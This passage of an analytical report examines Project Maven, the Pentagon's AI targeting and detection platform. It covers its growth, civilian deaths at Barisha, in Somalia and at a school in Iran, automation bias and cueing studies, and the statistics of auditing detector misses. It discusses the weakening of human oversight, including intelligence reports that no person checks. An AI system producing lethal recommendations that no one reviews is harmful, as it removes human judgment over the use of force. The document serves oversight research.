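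The starting figure of fewer than 100 is also doubtful if it refers to the whole American military. The Verge describes the first day in Iran as nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" attack on Iraq in 2003. That implies the 2003 attack had more than 500 targets, 14 years before Project Maven began. The low figure may describe what one headquarters could find and approve during an operation, which would make the tenfold increase more plausible.

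The number of targets also does not measure a campaign's success. Manson told Hendrix in April 2026 that the United States had struck more than 12,000 targets in Iran without achieving its stated aims.

### The system in late 2026

The Maven Smart System had become one of the military's main platforms by late 2026. NGA's Maven tools had 20,000 active users in May 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, Harper reports. If these counts are comparable, the number of users doubled about every seven months. Stanley said the platform had replaced "six, eight, ten" other data-analysis systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026).

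In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the platform a program of record, a formally approved program with its own budget line, by the end of September. He also moved its oversight to Stanley's office. According to CSIS, his reason was the platform's importance to the Pentagon's plan for connecting sensors and commanders across all the services. Feinberg was treating Maven as a tool of command rather than the help for analysts described in its 2017 founding memo.

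Analysts still use Maven for its original purpose. *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement* (Bredenkamp, 2026), submitted as testimony to Congress, describes how NGA's analysts use Maven's detections to "rapidly triage, exploit and disseminate intelligence". Bredenkamp also expected the agency's data intake to more than triple by fiscal year 2032.

NGA has also begun issuing some intelligence reports without a person writing or checking them. The plan was for Maven to send commanders fully machine-generated intelligence by June 2026, and the agency was already circulating such products in 2025. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then its director, said "no human hands" took part in producing one type of report, according to the blog Station HYPO. The trade site ExecutiveGov describes the practice as routine and reports that each product carries a standard label so that commanders, the defense secretary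 and the president know how it was made.

Manson confirmed in her 2026 interview with The Verge that NGA was producing reports no person had looked at or touched, so the agency has carried out the central part of the plan. These accounts do not include the number of reports, their error rate or the share that come from Maven. Readers can see from the label that nobody has checked a report, but they cannot use it to judge whether the report is right.

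### The car at Barisha

One night in October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a 35-year-old farm labourer named Barakat was heading home with two friends. They had finished a day's work at an olive press and stopped to buy coffee.

Most of the American surveillance focused on the compound. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven's software detected a vehicle the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. "Suddenly, we were hit," Barakat later told NPR, the American public radio network. The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

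Barakat says he and his friends were civilians. The American military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results. Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, in Manson's book. Shabibi combines that account with what Barakat told NPR.

On this account, the software worked as intended, finding a vehicle that people had overlooked. A test of recall and precision would count the detection as a success. But recognising a vehicle does not establish whether the people inside are fighters fleeing a raid or labourers going home. A person had to decide that, and the unreleased review might show what the commander knew.

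The detection probably still mattered, because nobody would have ordered an attack on a car they hadn't noticed. As with the person in the bushes in Somalia, the software had found something that people had missed, but this time two civilians may have died as a result. Better detection gives commanders more people and vehicles to decide about, and each decision can be wrong.

### Somalia before and after Maven

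One case cannot show whether Maven made strikes more or less dangerous for civilians overall. In November 2026, Shabibi and Airwars, a British group that monitors air strikes, published a study with The Intercept comparing alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017.

Airwars has records of alleged strikes and raids in Somalia since 2007. It says it took them over from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in 2019 and spent nine months reviewing them. Its researchers compile them from military statements, local and international news, photographs, videos and social media, according to The Intercept (2020). The first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the study. The last row is the number of deaths divided by the number of strikes.

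| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at a minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

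The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is less certain. About nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) harmed civilians in one group, compared with about 31 of 153 (one in five) in the other. If the underlying risk had not changed, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in four.

The rules for strikes had also changed. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", according to The Intercept (2019). Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Looser rules would probably produce more strikes and more harm per strike, with or without Maven.

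The study's "before" period also includes about eight months under the looser rules. A better test would compare those months with the months just after Maven arrived, when the rules were similar but the software was new. But the software probably had little influence at first, because the operators at Baledogle had disconnected it.

The best test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not. Shabibi (2026) notes in *Maven's dawn* that the military keeps the information needed for this comparison classified. Shabibi acknowledges the other explanations and calls it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role.

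The choice of dates also matters. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* summarises an earlier Airwars report that compared presidencies. Under Trump's first administration there were 276 strikes or ground operations and at least 134 civilian deaths, or 0.49 per operation. Under his two predecessors there were 67 operations and at least 59 deaths, or 0.88 per operation. By this comparison, civilian deaths per operation fell, although the older records may omit small strikes that killed nobody.

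The study therefore does not show that Maven caused the increase in civilian deaths, nor does it rule out that Maven made strikes safer than they would otherwise have been. But supporters cannot cite Somalia as a place where civilian harm visibly fell after the software arrived.

Official figures can't settle the matter. Mail & Guardian's *Civilian body count grows as US intensifies its war in Somalia* (2019) reports that the Pentagon told Congress in 2018 that its operations in Somalia had caused no civilian casualties in 2017, and that Amnesty International disputed this after investigating five incidents. In 2020 Airwars estimated that civilian deaths could be up to 69 times the military's count. Local reports can also be wrong, particularly about whether a dead man was a fighter.

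Outsiders now have even less information. US Africa Command had announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by the start of December, but it stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

### The case that better detection spares civilians

Supporters of Maven argue that many civilians die because people overlook them, and that software can help prevent this. Their best example is the shepherd in Afghanistan, whom Maven spotted much faster than an analyst had. A reliable detector might also have drawn attention to the child in Kabul in 2021.

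A key member of the Maven team, who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011, told Manson that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot", according to Kraus. This is hard to test, because the outcome would have depended on what the algorithm had learned to recognise. He added that a machine "can't be worse than a human", which is wrong as a general statement. In scores Bloomberg reported in 2024, soldiers correctly identified more tanks than Maven did.

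Supporters also expect the platform to make mistakes easier to investigate. Every piece of data carries a tag, so investigators could trace what a user saw before a strike, and headquarters can follow operations more closely. But the public benefits from these records only if the military releases what it finds, which it has not done for Barisha. According to Bot Mutiny, a Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Bot Mutiny's summary includes no company figures to support this.

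The supporters' case thus rests mainly on individual incidents and plausible reasoning. The reasoning is sound for civilians whom people overlook, if the software marks them in time and someone with authority stops the strike. It is weaker for civilians whom people see but mistake for fighters.

Total civilian deaths equal the number of strikes multiplied by the average civilian deaths per strike, so the number of strikes matters as well. In Somalia, strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the average would have had to fall by 58 per cent to keep civilian deaths at 25. If better software also makes commanders more willing to strike, total civilian deaths can rise even as the average per strike falls.

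### The school in Iran

On the first day of the war in 2026, American forces struck a girls' school in Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children, according to The Verge. The site had once been part of an Iranian naval base, but it was listed online as a school, and satellite images showed its playgrounds.

Early coverage focused on whether Claude had invented or misread something. The technology historian Kevin Baker argued in The Guardian that the cause was an outdated database, combined with a system fast enough "to make that failure lethal". The site's history is consistent with an outdated database, but it does not show whether Maven proposed the school as a target, whether a language model processed the information or whether anyone had time to check it. Al-Monitor reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the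 war.

Outdated data has caused such mistakes before. In 1999 American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because a map did not show that the embassy had moved. Manson told The Verge that someone had doubts and tried to call, but could not reach anyone in time. A connected platform could make it easier to raise such doubts, but it could also make it easier to send the wrong coordinates to a weapon before anyone questions them. For the school in Iran, a better detector would probably not have been enough, because the building was there. Somebody, or some other software, needed to compare the target record with the playgrounds and the online listing before the strike.

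## Whether oversight was restored or judgment moved into the filter

A person in the process oversees a decision only if they see the relevant evidence in time, understand it and can change the outcome. Each of these conditions can fail by itself. In Kabul, a child was visible before the launch, but nobody noticed. The analysts who watched the Uruzgan convoy reported children but had no power to stop the strike. Relevant evidence includes whatever counts against a strike, so an officer who sees a correctly marked truck but not the family climbing into it has not seen enough to oversee the decision.

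### Who decides what people see

Seven decisions determine what reaches the person who has to judge the footage.

| Decision | Before 2017 | With Maven | Can anyone inspect it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the camera points | The ground unit asked and the sensor operator aimed | The same people | Yes, but not what lay outside the frame |
| Which objects matter (object classes) | The analyst, guided by the unit's request | The Maven team | Insiders can read the list; the public knew its length and a few examples |
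| What counts as an example (labels) | Nobody in advance; the analyst described each object | Labellers, following engineers' instructions | Yes, if the images and labels survive |
| How much evidence is enough (threshold) | Each analyst, by feel | Analysts could move a slider in 2018; current practice is unclear | Only if the system saved the setting |
| How objects appear on screen (display) | Nobody marked them; analysts saw the camera picture | The Maven team and Palantir | The design, yes; one user's screen, only from saved records |
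| Whether a mark is right | No marks; the crew and commander judged the analyst's report | A user who accepts or rejects the mark | Yes, if the platform's records include it |
| What happens to unflagged footage | Analysts watched most live video; supervisors chose which recordings to neglect | Nobody looks unless a supervisor or analyst chooses to | Only while the military keeps the footage |

Maven did not take over the decision about where to point the cameras, and no detector can mark a person the camera never filmed. Detections could still influence that decision. If the software reports many trucks in one valley, commanders may send more drones there, which will then film more trucks. The next valley may have just as many trucks that go unnoticed because fewer drones are filming it.

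The middle of the table changed most. An analyst used to decide within a few seconds what mattered, what it was and how sure to be. Engineers and labellers now settle much of this months earlier, without seeing the scene. The class list, like the threshold, can also apply to every feed, so leaving rocket launchers off it weakens monitoring on every feed that uses it until someone adds them to the list.

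Software also makes some of these choices easier to inspect. Nobody could look up how sure the Uruzgan crew needed to be before reporting a rifle, or compare that with how sure they needed to be before reporting a child. A software threshold is a number, so an investigator who has the footage, the right version of the software and its settings can rerun the software and see which marks a lower threshold would have shown.

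So far this helps only people inside the military. According to Lucy Suchman's *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), the Pentagon claimed that all 5,000 documents about Google's work on Maven were exempt from freedom-of-information law.

### The case that Maven restored oversight

Unwatched footage had no oversight. If software marks a truck in a recording that nobody would have opened, a person can look at the truck and decide whether it matters, so even an unreliable detector adds some oversight of this footage.

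The argument is strongest for wide-area motion imagery. Shanahan told OTH in 2017 that AI was essential for Gorgon Stare because analysts "cannot possibly look at the entire scene". Without software, analysts would realistically have left most of the picture unexamined, so it makes little sense to compare the detector with an attentive person studying every street.

People also filter what they see, because they tire, miss rare objects and interpret ambiguous movements to fit what they expect. In Somalia, Maven marked the person in the bushes, whom all the analysts had missed. Shanahan also did not want engineers to make the choices alone. Analysts sat with them from the beginning, and he expected those analysts to use the algorithms in ways the engineers had not foreseen.

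But a correct detection does not always add full oversight. At Barisha, Maven reportedly detected the car, so the commander could know that a vehicle was there but not who was inside. Whether the detection gave anyone more control over the use of force depends on what else the commander could see and how much time there was to check.

Checking marks on old recordings also takes an analyst's time. If the analyst leaves a live feed to do it, that feed gets less attention.

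### The case that judgment moved into the software

The opposing argument is that engineers decide in advance what is worth seeing, and everyone else then treats the rest of the footage as empty. Maven's first 38 object classes suited the campaign against the Islamic State. An analyst watching a market might notice that it was strangely quiet, but a detector marks only the people who are there. Software could compare the number of people with last week's count, but only if somebody had thought to ask for that comparison.

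When a stretch of video has no marks, an analyst cannot tell from that alone whether nothing is there, the software missed an object on its list, or the video shows something outside the list.

When the detector doesn't flag a clip, analysts have good reason to believe that the clip contains none of the objects on its list. In the earlier example of 60,000 one-minute clips, the detector with the looser threshold left 58,747 clips unflagged, and only six of those, about one in 9,800, contained a rocket launcher. An analyst who assumes that an unflagged clip has no launcher will almost always be right, and analysts learn from this to stop checking. But the lack of a flag is almost no evidence about objects outside the list. If the detector has no class for a man digging beside a road, he is roughly as likely to be in an unflagged clip as he was before the software ran.

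In *Guns Don’t Kill People…And Neither Do Robots (Yet)*, a review of Manson's book, the former intelligence officer Pollard writes that this could turn the person making the decision into "a validator of machine-assisted workflows", even if that person formally remains in the loop. Pollard nevertheless places the danger in human choices and asks whether technologists, operators or policymakers are making them. On this view, judgment has moved from the analyst to the people who chose the classes, wrote the labelling instructions and set the pace of work, rather than to the machine.

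The two arguments are mostly about different footage. Maven's supporters are right about recordings and wide-area imagery that nobody would have examined. The critics have the stronger case on live full-motion video, which Air Force analysts already watched almost in full. If those analysts look only at what the software marks, people will see less of it than before. Shanahan described analysts staring at the screen while the software works as the "worst of both worlds". That arrangement wastes their time but is the safest for oversight.

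NGA's machine-made intelligence reports move the most judgment into the filter, because a commander who reads only the report cannot tell what the software left out.

### Suchman on accuracy

Suchman, who studies technology and the military at Lancaster University, argues that officials confuse two kinds of accuracy. One is whether a weapon hits what its user aimed at, and the other is whether that was a legitimate target. A missile can land within a metre of the chosen car and still kill people who were not legitimate targets, and a more precise missile would not correct that mistake.

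She takes the idea of "inventing accuracy" from Donald MacKenzie's 1990 book on nuclear missile guidance. The planners MacKenzie studied already knew which installations they wanted to hit, so they measured accuracy by where the missile would land. In the drone campaigns, opponents usually wore no uniform, and deciding who counted as an opponent was harder than hitting the chosen target.

The same distinction applies to tests of a detector. Engineers who argue about whether software is ready for war have long separated the question of whether a program meets its specification from the question of whether the specification suits the world in which people will use the program. Recall and precision measure only whether the detector meets its specification. A perfect score for finding trucks would not show that trucks were the right thing to look for, or that striking one was lawful.

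Suchman also objects to identifying enemies by their behaviour. In 2013 Letitia Long, then NGA's director, promoted this method and quoted a Northrop Grumman technologist who wrote that "it is by their actions that enemies are visible". Suchman argues that the method reduces activity to movement, and movement to changes between video frames, because software can measure those. This leaves out the reason for a journey, so a car that leaves its usual route looks the same whether the driver is avoiding a checkpoint or taking a relative to hospital.

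Her main evidence on identification is the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count of 3,341 people killed by American drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2015.

| How the count classified the dead | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-profile targets | 52 | 1.6% |
| Children | 190 | 5.7% |
| Other civilians | 534 | 16.0% |
| "Other" | 2,565 | 76.8% |

These figures undermine official claims that drones let the United States reliably tell terrorists from civilians, although many people in the last group may have been low-ranking fighters. All of these strikes took place before Maven, so the figures are evidence that people identified targets badly without it. Maven's supporters could cite them to argue for better software.

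Suchman concludes that more automation "can only serve to exacerbate" these problems. Fitzgerald (2025) extends her argument in *Death by Data*, holding that turning life into data creates a bias towards action. Something similar can happen without AI. Suchman cites Jon Lindsay's account of a special operations task force in which he served in Iraq's Anbar province. The task force produced targets, as it was supposed to, and Lindsay found that its targeting process reinforced its narrow view of the area and its preference for raids.

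Supporters of military AI have made arguments relevant to hers, though not in direct reply. Shanahan accepts much of her distinction. He told OTH that machines should do what they do best so that people could do "the reasoning part" and supply the context. The strength of this answer depends on whether people have the time and information to do that reasoning or see mostly the software's marks.

Kraus also argues that software can spot civilians whom people miss, which is a more direct challenge to Suchman. Whether a strike is lawful depends partly on whether a child is beside the car, so better detection can help people judge a strike's legitimacy, and Suchman's "can only" is too strong. But she is right that detection cannot establish who the adults in the car are. She also quotes the security scholar Lauren Wilcox, who wrote about Uruzgan that sharper vision is unlikely to prevent mistakes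 when observers already feel that the people in view are dangerous. That fits how the crew heard the reports of children and then explained them away.

### How machine cues change where people look

Experiments on visual search help explain why people who use cues look less at everything else. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, uses a standard model of a person checking objects one at a time. Let *N* be the number of objects, *t* the time needed to inspect one and *a* the time needed to respond. The average search times are then:

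- Without a cue, when the target is present: *a* + *tN*/2
- Without a cue, when the target is absent: *a* + *tN*
- With a cue that is always right: *a* + *t*

Suppose a scene has 48 objects and each takes a quarter of a second to inspect. Leaving out response time, an unaided searcher needs six seconds on average to find the target and 12 seconds to be sure it is absent. With a perfect cue, the searcher needs a quarter of a second. The cue saves time because the searcher skips the other 47 objects. If one of those objects is important but has no cue, the searcher may never look at it.

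Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) tested this danger in a study for the US Army, *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*. Eight civilians and eight military personnel sat in a room with hilly terrain displayed on its walls, wearing glasses that simulated a helmet display. They searched the terrain for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines. For every tank and half the mines, but none of the soldiers, an arrow pointed towards the target and changed into a frame-like mark once the target was in view.

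In two of every 20 searches, the researchers also placed a nuclear device near a tank or a soldier. They told participants that reporting the device took priority over everything else. They never cued the device, but they gave it higher contrast than the other targets to make it easier to see.

The cues helped people find the expected targets but drew their attention away from the nuclear device. People noticed the device more often when the cue lay directly over the target in the scene than when it stayed at a fixed place on the display. Maven's boxes are more like the first kind of cue, so the experiment suggests that they do less harm than a separate alert panel would, though they may still do some.

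This matters for Maven because its list may omit some of the most important things in a video. But the study had only 16 participants, who viewed still scenes rather than following a live operation in a team. Yeh and colleagues also reviewed earlier work on overlaid displays and judged that such failures were rare and that the overall benefits far outweighed them.

Later studies support parts of the finding:

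- Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, found that people noticed unexpected targets more often when the cues were only partly reliable.
- Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, had 56 people search for an object among 48 in a room, with cues that were sometimes wrong. Warden's later review cites this study among those showing that people tend to follow such mistakes, especially when the cue looks realistic.
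- Warden's own three experiments used a wide desktop display, an augmented-reality headset and a virtual-reality scene. Cues made search more efficient in all three, but people also followed wrong ones. The results showed only a trend towards missing an important target without a cue.
- *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (2024), a doctoral thesis from Flinders University in Australia, found that useful cues narrowed people's attention and made them worse at finding targets without cues. The result held in virtual reality too.

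These experiments give strong evidence that cues speed up search and good evidence that people follow wrong cues. It is less certain how often cues make people miss something more important, since Warden found only a trend. None of the experiments measured drone analysts using Maven.

Yeh's result on reliability implies that as the software improves, its remaining misses become less likely to be noticed. An analyst who sees the software make mistakes keeps looking around the rest of the picture, but has less reason to do so as the mistakes become rarer.

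### How readily people accept a machine's answer

Automation bias also affects what people do with a mark once they have seen it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practised five times with feedback, then completed ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft.

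After each answer, most participants received advice that the researchers attributed to either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The adviser was described as either extensively tested or still being tested. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong, and participants could change their answer after receiving it.

Participants changed their first answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, but this understates how often they switched when the adviser disagreed with them. There were only two possible answers, and half the kinds of advice were wrong, so the advice would have contradicted their first answer in about half of these rounds. If they switched only when the adviser disagreed, they did so in about 46 per cent of disagreements.

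Reliance on AI advice depended on how much people knew about AI. The estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. When the adviser was described as extensively tested, people switched most often for a human analyst, but when it was described as still being tested, they switched more often for the AI.

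The switching rates do not measure automation bias directly, because they combine bad changes with good ones, in which people rightly accepted a correction to a wrong answer. A separate analysis covered participants who had done badly during practice. Of their changes between right and wrong answers, the share that went from wrong to right rose from about 50 per cent among people with little AI background to nearly 70 per cent among those with the most.

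The researchers argue that the public is a fair substitute for the fairly junior personnel who would do the task. But their participants got only slightly more than half the practice aircraft right, and trained analysts should do better. Skill seems to reduce reliance on advice. Participants who got every practice aircraft right switched answers about 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right and received AI advice.

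The participants also committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, a protection that a Maven user may lack. When Maven draws a box around an object and labels it a truck, the user sees the label first and never has to form an independent opinion. For important decisions, the military could hide the label until the user has entered their own.

Horowitz and Kahn also mention two Patriot air-defence missile accidents that killed three people in 2003. The missiles' automated tracking and identification systems made errors, and although crews were present, their organisations usually relied on the automatic settings.

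Kraus reports that one officer described his approvals of Maven's conclusions as "Accept. Accept. Accept." The remark suggests that the process was too fast for careful judgment, though it does not show that any approvals were wrong. If Maven had marked tanks that were clearly visible on an open road, a trained officer might need only a moment to check each one.

The number of approvals is a poor test of the officer's judgment. If 90 of every 100 marks are correct, an officer who accepts all of them without looking will be right 90 times. To find out whether the officer adds anything, someone would have to count how many of the ten wrong marks the officer rejects. Manson told Hendrix that the military would also need to disclose how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to check each target. She also asked Bateman whether a user who disagrees with the machine will first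 doubt the machine or themselves.

### What a full audit would cost

Checking what the software left out is much harder than checking accepted marks, because people have already looked at the accepted marks. In the 60,000-clip example, the detector with the looser threshold found 54 of the 60 launchers. To find the other six, auditors would have to search the 58,747 unflagged clips.

Suppose they watch a random sample of *n* clips. Any one missed launcher has a chance of 1 − *n*/58,747 of staying outside the sample. The chance that all six do so is about:

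(1 − *n*/58,747)⁶

The auditors need to watch about 23,000 clips, or 385 hours of video, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one clip that the software missed. Analysts needed 21 hours to watch everything the software flagged.

If 1,000 hours of footage arrive every day, this audit would need about 69 analysts working 39 hours a week, compared with about 180 to watch all the footage once. The filter would still save labour, but the audit would add back more than a third of the work, and finding a single miss would not be enough to estimate the detector's recall with any confidence.

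The calculation also assumes that auditors notice every launcher in the clips they watch. If they miss 30 per cent, as people did in the baggage-screening experiment when targets were rare, they have to watch about 33,000 clips, or 550 hours. Launchers are even rarer in the unflagged clips than targets were in that experiment, so auditors could miss more than 30 per cent and have to watch more clips.

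A worse detector would be easier to audit because its misses are more common, so reviewers would need to check fewer clips to find one. With the stricter threshold, the software misses 18 launchers, and a sample of about 9,200 clips has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

A small audit can be misleading. Suppose auditors watch 1,000 unflagged clips, which takes about 17 hours, and find no launcher. At 95 per cent confidence, the software could still have missed up to about 175 launchers in the whole collection. Since it found 54, its recall could be as low as 24 per cent. An official could truthfully say that a check of 1,000 clips had found no misses, but that would be little evidence of how well the software worked.

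Auditors could spread the work out by watching 1,000 clips from each day's footage, but they would need about a month to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a miss. If the team revised its algorithm as often as it did during Maven's first field trial, a month's results would mix errors from many versions.

### Cheaper checks

Auditors can plant test clips whose contents they already know, so they don't have to search for rare misses. They could add 200 clips that contain launchers to the recorded footage and count how many the software flags. If it flags 180, the estimated recall is 90 per cent, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. The auditors can then send the flagged test clips to analysts without warning, to see whether they recognise the launchers. They can also test approvals by planting wrong marks in an exercise and counting how many an officer accepts.

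The result applies only to launchers like those in the test. If all 200 stand on open ground, the test does not measure how well the software detects launchers under trees. Engineers may also adjust the software until it does well on familiar test clips, so the auditors need a steady supply of new ones. They must also keep the planted clips out of live operations, since somebody might otherwise act on a launcher that does not exist.

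Another approach is to run a second, independent detector on all the footage. Suppose the first finds 54 launchers, the second finds 48, and both find the same 43. The second has then found five that the first missed. If the two make independent errors, auditors can also estimate the total:

54 × 48 / 43 ≈ 60

Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. People would have to check the second detector's false alarms, which could total 20 hours of video at a rate of 2 per cent.

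The method's weakness is that it assumes the two detectors miss launchers independently. If another 15 launchers were hidden under nets and neither detector could recognise them, the estimate would still be 60 when the true total was 75, and the first detector's recall would appear to be 90 per cent when it was really 72. Detectors trained on the same data, as Maven's first four were, are especially likely to share such gaps. A useful second detector would need different training images, and preferably a different kind of sensor.

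Auditors can also concentrate on unflagged clips with scores just below the threshold. Suppose four of the six missed launchers are among the 3,000 highest-scoring unflagged clips. Watching about 1,600 of those clips gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. That takes 26 hours, compared with 385 for a random sample of all unflagged clips.

But this method concentrates on clips with uncertain scores, so it can miss the detector's confident mistakes. The other two launchers may have scores close to zero. To allow for this, auditors could watch half of the 3,000 high-scoring clips and 1 per cent of the rest. Each launcher found in the first group would then count as two in the estimate, and each one found in the second as 100. The audit would usually find none in the second group, but a single discovery there would change the estimate greatly. Scores can also be unreliable in unfamiliar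 conditions, as the Air Force's overconfident experimental program showed.

Analysts can also check the software against known events. After a rocket attack, they can search the stored footage for the launcher and see whether the software had flagged it. This finds real misses with little searching, but it covers only launchers that fired and were in view. It also works only if the military has kept the unflagged footage.

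All these checks test for objects that somebody has already named. To find out whether the list leaves out something important, a person has to watch ordinary unflagged footage without being told what to look for. No sample size guarantees success, because nobody knows how common the unnamed thing is. A regular random sample would at least give an analyst the chance to notice a strangely quiet market, but that would help only if the analyst could get someone to act on it.
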